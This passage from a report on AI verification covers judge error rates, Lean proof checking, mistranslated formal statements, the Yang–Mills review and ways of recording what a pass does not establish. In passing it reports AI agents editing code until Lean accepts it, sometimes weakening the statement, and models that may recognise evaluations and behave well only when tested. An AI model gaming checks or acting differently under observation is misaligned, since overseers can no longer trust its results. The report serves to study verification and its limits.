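| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 11 | 40 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures. Some of those verdicts may reflect a different criterion from that of the annotators, who had agreed to count an episode as compliant if the agent made a mistake but corrected it by the end. A judge given the whole policy might well fail an episode for that mistake. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts on τ-bench, described earlier, differed from the reference check for a similar reason.

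The write check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it was almost guaranteed to, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if the agent made a change that the task did not call for, which is exactly what the check detects. The check missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about the records. In 25 of these, the task did call for a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

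The benchmark's scoring also has a gap, because an agent can reach the correct final state through actions the policy forbids. Im cites a 2026 study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8 to 17 per cent of the agents' changes to the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

The exact rates may not apply to current systems. The agents and the main judge were models from 2025, all the judges came from one company, and 11 forbidden changes are too few to compare the judges precisely. The two annotators also worked for the same employer. But even with a stronger judge, people will still need to decide which of the three properties a pass should cover.

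A verifier is also limited by the evidence it receives. Im tested an AI check that reviewed each change before the agent could make it. The check received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the check could not confirm it and repeatedly rejected a legitimate request.

### What a proof checker settles

Proof checkers come closest to applying a criterion without error. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Apart from rare bugs in Lean itself, a pass establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people intended.

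*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates the gap with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for any two non-negative numbers a and b. If an AI system adds the assumption that both numbers are at least 1, Lean will accept a proof of the restricted theorem, but the theorem no longer covers cases where either number is below 1.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody can prove it, so people who try should discover the error. A weakened statement can have a valid proof, and then only someone who reads the statement will notice the problem.

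Automatic safeguards catch only some of these faults. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper on checking whether mathematical results are new, describes adding one safeguard after another. The checks first passed an empty file, later a file that defined a mathematical concept simply as "True", then one with a correct definition but no theorem, and eventually one with half the theorem missing. The paper points out that a program that examines only the form of the code can't decide whether the code means the same as the original.

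### How often formal statements miss the meaning

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often this happens. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced translations that Lean accepted as well formed for 198 of the statements (87.2 per cent). Two AI judges considered 131 of these translations faithful. People reviewed the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were mistranslations, so at least 27 per cent of the accepted translations did not match the original. An expert's check of a sample of the translations the judges had approved suggests there were a few more.

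Some errors were subtle. One statement concerned a set of matrices closed under products and inverses, which must contain the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the translation, but it doesn't contain the identity.

Giving the agent Lean's error messages increased the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. The agent kept editing the code until Lean accepted it, which sometimes changed the statement's meaning.

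Newer models made far fewer confirmed errors. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94 per cent of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96 per cent. GPT-5.2, as the judge, rejected 25 of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 29 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but a closer AI review found that only one of the 25 and three of the 29 were real mistranslations, or 0.5 and 1.4 per cent of each model's compiled translations.

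These figures are lower limits, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. But the improvement is large, and it affects how far the judge's rejections can be trusted. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that misjudges 10 per cent of faithful translations and 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. They calculate that 79 per cent of its rejections are correct when 30 per cent of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8 per cent are correct when 1 per cent are unfaithful.

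Careful human checking also sometimes finds nothing to correct. In *M2F* (2026), an expert checked the formal statements of all the textbook theorems that the system would have to prove, comparing each with its source, and found them all faithful.

Research claims are harder to match to a formal statement than textbook theorems, which are short and use concepts that are usually already in Lean's library. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and adds that nobody has yet checked the whole collection systematically. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but readers can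 easily misread "comes with Lean code" as "proved in Lean".

Mickus and Petkevičius found a similar gap in a collaborative project on faster methods of multiplying whole numbers. Its website marked five of the project's ten goals as proved, but only three of those proofs established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants. Counting individual entries instead of goals would have overstated the project's progress even more, since 88 per cent of entries were marked as proved.

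Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking its proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but a mathematician who knows Lean can read a two-line statement of the theorem and spot a mistake. But some statements depend on long chains of definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and according to Xena, its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, and Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

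Xena argues that the best evidence for this statement being right is that an AI system proved it. A mistake in one of the definitions could easily have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof is a good reason for some confidence in the statement, but it offers less protection against mistaken definitions that make the theorem weaker.

AI judges can help with the comparison, but they sometimes accept statements that are weaker than the originals and sometimes miss results that have been formalised. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9 per cent of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash called formalised were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4 per cent of the results that the code did formalise.

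A correct formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof in the accompanying paper is correct, a point made in the subtitle of *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). The two can reach the same theorem by different steps, and the verifier has checked only the formal one.

### The Yang–Mills review

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined theory in four dimensions. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed it. On 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and whether the formal proof matched the informal account.

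Douglas and colleagues report in their statement of 25 November that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The announced result was therefore right, but Lean's acceptance of the first formal theorem had not established it. They write that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

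The existence proof is also only half of the Yang–Mills problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The other half is to prove the mass gap, the claim that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. The problem remains open (Antipov, 2026, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, "Yang–Mills theory in simple terms"). The check of the existence proof does not cover the mass gap.

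Lean also can't check whether a proof gives proper credit, since a proof is equally valid whoever had the ideas. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. This doesn't weaken the theorem, but it matters to anyone deciding how much of the achievement is new.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, had been found and formally verified. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls this a moment of enormous historic significance, but adds that the principles behind the institute's prizes concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. A proof checked in Lean can establish that the hypothesis is true before anyone can explain why.

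The Yang–Mills review took about a month, and critics objected that the experts were withholding the proof during that time. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge good arguments on both sides and have since released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed. They still favour a short, fixed delay before groups like theirs publish such proofs, so that each proof can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish.

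## Writing down what a pass does not establish

A team can list what a pass does not establish for any verifier, and it can derive most of the entries step by step. It first needs a precise claim, such as that one judge accepted one version of a program under one written criterion, so that it can ask what the claim does not cover. A claim like "this model is safe" is too vague for anyone to make such a list. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

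### Deriving the unsupported claims

The team works through the four claims that a pass combines, from the verdict the verifier returned to the property the team wants. At each step, the team asks what must be true for the next claim to follow, and which test could have shown that it was false. If there was no such test, the team adds the claim to the list of what a pass does not establish.

Suppose a shop's billing software rounds some refunds to the wrong cent, and a coding agent writes a patch to fix it. The verifier, an AI judge, reads the bug report, the patch and the project's test results, and passes the patch.

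- **The verifier returned a yes.** The judge looked at this patch with the software libraries installed that day. The pass does not cover later dates, since a library update next week could break the repair.
- **The output met the criterion.** The judge's error rates come from earlier patches by the same agent, so they may not hold for other versions of the agent. The earlier patches also contained ordinary mistakes, and nobody had written one to fool the judge, so the rates say nothing about deliberate deception.
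- **A competent person would agree.** The error rates depend on engineers' labels. Any mistake that the engineers and the judge share is missing from the rates, so this part of the error is unmeasured.
- **The output has the wanted property.** The tests cover refunds in euros and dollars, which leaves out other inputs, such as refunds in yen. The judge was not asked about other criteria, such as security.

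A system that can recognise a test may behave well only when it suspects one, so a clean record is weak evidence against deception. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A team with no test designed to catch such behaviour should list deception as unchecked, even if its verifier has never found any.

The derivation could go on indefinitely, so the team keeps only the claims that a reader might plausibly infer from the word "passed".

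### Not checked, no result, or failed

Each entry on the list also needs a status, because a claim can lack support for different reasons.

"Not checked" means nobody ran a test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested abilities central to a loss of human control over AI, such as evading oversight or self-replication. A model's scores on those questions are therefore not evidence that it has or lacks these abilities.

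"Checked without result" means that somebody ran a test but it did not settle the question. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on its abilities, but the tasks were not enough to establish one. METR still learned that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, but a reader who knew only that METR had tested the model might assume METR had found a limit.

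"Checked and failed" means the test returned a negative result, so the next step is a repair. A check that produced no result needs a better test instead.

Some verifiers merge the last two. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a verifier for AI agents that marks each criterion as met or unmet. If Sauron runs out of budget before deciding, it marks the criterion as unmet. This is a safe default for a release gate, and it apparently caused few errors in the paper's main test, where, with the strongest model, 94 per cent of unmet verdicts matched human labels. But a reader can't tell from "unmet" whether the agent failed or the verifier stopped early.

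The pass rate also depends on how a team counts inconclusive results. Suppose a verifier passes 60 of 100 patches, fails 25 and reaches no result on 15. The pass rate is 60 per cent if the team counts the 15 as failures, 71 per cent if it leaves them out, and 75 per cent if it counts them as passes. Publishing all three counts lets readers see how much this choice affects the rate.

### Verdicts between pass and fail

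A verifier's verdict can also include these distinctions. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one AI model turns a task into a list of required conditions. This model never sees the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something it happened to achieve. Other models propose a check for each condition, run it and review the evidence. Each check ends as "holds", "refuted", "unavailable" (the check could not run in that environment) or "failed" (the check or its review did not finish).

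An ordinary program, not a model, then combines the results:

| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the finished work itself |
| Supported | As above, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | At least one check was unavailable, and all the others hold |
| Unverified | A check failed to finish, or the only evidence is the log of the agent's actions |
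| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a required condition is false |

A crash, a timeout or missing evidence can therefore lower a verdict but never turn it into a pass. The verdict can still be wrong, for example if the first model leaves out a condition.

The researchers tested the method by having it choose among five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks with both good and bad attempts, it succeeded on 30, while a judge that used the same underlying model but gave numerical scores succeeded on 24. However, a task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for first was good, and five verdicts are likely to produce more ties than fine-grained scores. Under that rule, a verifier that gave every attempt the same verdict would succeed on all 36. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that graded verdicts are more accurate, although a reader does learn more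 from them.

An AI judge given an undecided option may not use it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges on a fact-checking dataset with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. Of 150 claims labelled as conflicting, a panel of three judges chose a side on 18.7 per cent, and four newer judges, tested individually, did so on 21.3 to 48.0 per cent. The instructions described the conflicting verdict in detail, gave three examples and forbade choosing a side in such cases. One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged use by people with lung disease. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

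The judges often seemed able to detect conflicting evidence even when they had wrongly chosen a side. When Xu asked them afresh whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of them answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had made this error, and for fewer than 12 per cent of those on which choosing a side had been right. Asking about each part of a claim separately reduced the errors, but partly because the judges then began to label one-sided evidence as conflicting. All these rates depend on the dataset's labels. Nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels, so the judges may sometimes have been right to choose a side.

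A team should therefore include cases in the calibration set where the undecided verdicts are correct, and measure how often its judge uses them. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* lets a program assign the final verdict, which removes one opportunity for a model to overcommit, but models still decide whether each condition holds.

### Recording limits, assumptions and doubts

Verdict grades leave out most of the list, and several groups have proposed ways to record the rest. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) breaks each claim about an AI agent's work into six parts: the event, the property claimed, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat it is meant to address. In the paper's main example, a person approves an agent's action, and the system signs the approval and stores a digital fingerprint of it elsewhere. These mechanisms support the claim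 that an approval was recorded and guard against someone later denying or altering it. The limitation is that they do not establish that the person had the authority to approve the action or that approving it was wise.

Brömme also proposes a simple measure of coverage:

coverage = expected events with a valid record / all expected events

The second number has to come from a list drawn up independently of the records. The same applies to checks. If a team planned 12 checks and has results for nine, its coverage is 0.75. If it counts only the checks that left a result, it gets nine out of nine, which hides the three missing checks. Brömme's model is conceptual, and the paper does not test it on a real system.

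In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that a record of a decision should let a reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from this, including what the resulting status does not establish. Brandes's earlier records of changes to public registries had a field for this named "claims_not_supported". In one invented example, a company clears a photograph for a campaign's own web page. The record includes an entry that the clearance does not extend to paid social media, because the licence does not cover that use. Without that entry, a colleague who saw only the word "released" could easily use the picture in an advertisement.

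seL4 is a kernel, the core part of an operating system, with a formal proof that its code follows its specification. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually thorough list of what the proof takes for granted, including about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the system, and correctly working hardware. The proof also assumes that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory, so anyone who connects a device with direct memory access must verify its driver. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The project states that this is known to be untrue, since the proof does not cover timing.

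This list can be nearly exhaustive because anyone writing a machine-checked proof has to state most of what they rely on. The project names virtual memory as an exception, where readers have to trust that the developers found all the necessary conditions. People can use an AI judge without stating any of their assumptions, so a list for a judge will have more gaps.

People can still infer too much from a well-documented proof. In the 2022 slides *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick corrects the inference from "I have downloaded seL4" to "my system is verified". Not every configuration of seL4 is verified, and the security of the whole system also depends on its design and how it starts up.

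An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as being safe to use. It supports a main claim with smaller claims and evidence, and it can also list defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if they proved true. The limits discussed so far leave the claim intact. For example, the claim about refunds is unaffected if nobody has checked the billing patch for security. A defeater would be that the project's tests never run the changed code, because their results would then be no evidence for the repair. A defeater also suggests a check, which in this case is to record which lines the tests run.

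Anthropic's risk report resembles an assurance case. Its section on misalignment, the possibility that AI models pursue aims their developers did not intend, lists eight claims, followed by limitations. The first limitation, that the models' hidden capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, would defeat the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

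Assessors can apply the same discipline to their own work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses at the start that the review was fairly lightweight, that it was based only on Anthropic's report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk. That last doubt matters most, because a method that would produce the same result whether the risk was low or high provides little evidence.

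Readers also need to know which evidence they can't inspect. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that the tests cover every serious threat and bring out a model's full abilities. It also argues that regulators should halt development if an evaluation shows unacceptable danger or if the assumptions are poorly justified. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so a strict version of the rule could halt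 much work at once. The rule would also give developers a reason to declare as few assumptions as possible, so someone else would need the power to add to the list.

### A statement for one patch

The tables below show a complete statement for the billing patch, with invented details.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Patch for bug 212, version 3, with the libraries installed on 1 December 2026 |
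| Verifier | AI judge, version 2.4, with a link to its full version record |
| Criterion | The patch corrects the rounding of refunds in euros and dollars and breaks none of the existing refund tests |
| Verdict | Pass, 1 December 2026 |
| Calibration set | 200 patches drawn at random from the same agent's work; two engineers labelled each one between 2 and 13 November 2026 without seeing the judge's verdict |
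| Sensitivity | The judge passed 90 of 100 good patches: 0.90 (95 per cent interval 0.83 to 0.94) |
| Specificity | The judge rejected 70 of 100 bad patches: 0.70 (0.60 to 0.78) |
| Passes that were good | 90 of 120: 0.75 (0.67 to 0.82) |
| Supported claims | The judge accepted this version under this criterion. If the patch resembles those in the calibration set, there is about a 75 per cent chance that the engineers would call it good |

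The second table gives the unsupported claims, with the decision that each one blocks.

| Unsupported claim | Status | Blocked decision |
|---|---|---|
| The repair is certainly right | Checked without a conclusive result: a quarter of similar passes were wrong | Release to customers before an engineer has reviewed it |
| The patch handles currencies without cents, such as the yen | Not checked | Use in shops that trade in those currencies |
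| The patch is secure | Not checked | Access to live payment data |
| The patch is fast enough for the month-end refunds | Checked without result: the test server crashed | Use in the month-end run |
| The patch meets the project's documentation rules | Checked and failed: no entry in the change log | Merging into the main code |
| The judge catches patches written to deceive it | Not checked | Accepting patches from unknown contributors on the judge's word |
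| The engineers and the judge share no mistakes | Not checked | Quoting 75 per cent as the chance that the patch is correct |

The statement stops being valid if:

- anyone changes the patch or the code it relies on
- a customer or engineer finds a refund that it rounds wrongly
- the team finds that the judge had changed between the calibration and the verdict
- the team revises the standard behind the engineers' labels
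- 1 March 2027 arrives without a renewal

Updating the judge or the coding agent does not affect this verdict, because the old judge reached it by assessing the old agent's work. Verdicts by an updated judge, or on an updated agent's work, need new error rates.

Some organisations already publish limits like these. AI Assurance Lab's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* describes assessments of AI tools for clinical learners at UMass Chan Medical School. The findings apply only to the version and configuration tested, the 25 test scenarios do not represent every situation, and the assessment does not establish any effect on patients. A new model, revised instructions or a different group of learners can trigger a reassessment. The lab states these limits clearly but does not tie them to particular decisions.

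### Boilerplate, inattention and gaps

Some evidence supports the criticism that such statements turn into boilerplate. Brandes examined 25 public notices in which online platforms explained why they had restricted something, as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. No notice described in the platform's own words what the restriction did not establish. This is partly because the official form's only field for such limits is a yes-or-no question about whether the content is illegal. But the form does have a text field for why the content broke a rule, and 18 of the 25 notices gave no such reason in any text field. One platform had filled a required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", the French for "empty". A language model coded the notices and Brandes checked the coding, so the exact counts are uncertain.

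Brandes found the same fault in the five sample records distributed with Brandes's own format. The records cover subjects from data labels to software, but all use identical text to explain how to challenge a decision.

A team can test for boilerplate by asking whether a sentence would be equally true of any similar output. "This patch may contain errors" should be cut because it applies to any patch, whereas "Nobody tested refunds in yen" gives specific information. Software can also flag sentences that recur across many statements. Neither test catches a false statement. Brandes rewrote one record to hide a dissenting vote, and the altered record still passed all four automatic checks.

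People may also not read the list, or may read it and carry on as before. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment with 669 writers, who received AI-written paragraphs expressing their political views. Some had to acknowledge a warning twice, such as one saying that AI tends to make a person's opinion seem more extreme. Without a warning, 23.1 per cent edited the AI's paragraph and 57.8 per cent preferred it to their own. No version of the warning reliably changed either figure.

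Warnings might even backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) discusses how people who see the same warning repeatedly start to ignore it, and how they may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

This evidence is thin and indirect. The writers saw general warnings and could judge the paragraphs for themselves, but an engineer can't see from a pass that nobody tested yen. Brandes did not study whether people use records better when the records state their limits, but cites a user study in which a disclosure's structure affected whether it achieved its purpose. A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Engineers would all receive the same set of passes, half of the engineers would also receive a list of the claims each pass doesn't support, and the experimenters would count how many bad patches each group released.

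Until someone does this, it is safer not to depend on readers' attention. If each exclusion blocks a decision, the release software can enforce it. The billing patch then can't reach live payment data until somebody attaches a security review, even if nobody has read the statement. This also discourages boilerplate, because a vague exclusion gives the software nothing to block.

Enforcement gives people who want to release something a reason to remove exclusions. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, somebody changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. The person waiting for the release should therefore not be able to delete exclusions, and the software should keep every earlier version of the list.

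No list of exclusions can be complete, and a long one may suggest that everything missing from it is fine. The remedy is to treat the supported claims as the complete list and everything else as unsupported by default. The named exclusions then cover only the mistakes that readers are most likely to make. For example, a refund in Kuwaiti dinars, which have three decimal places, might later go wrong. If the supported claim covered only euros and dollars, nobody had grounds to rely on the patch for dinars, even though nobody had thought to exclude them. The team can add unusual decimal places to the questions it asks about the next patch.
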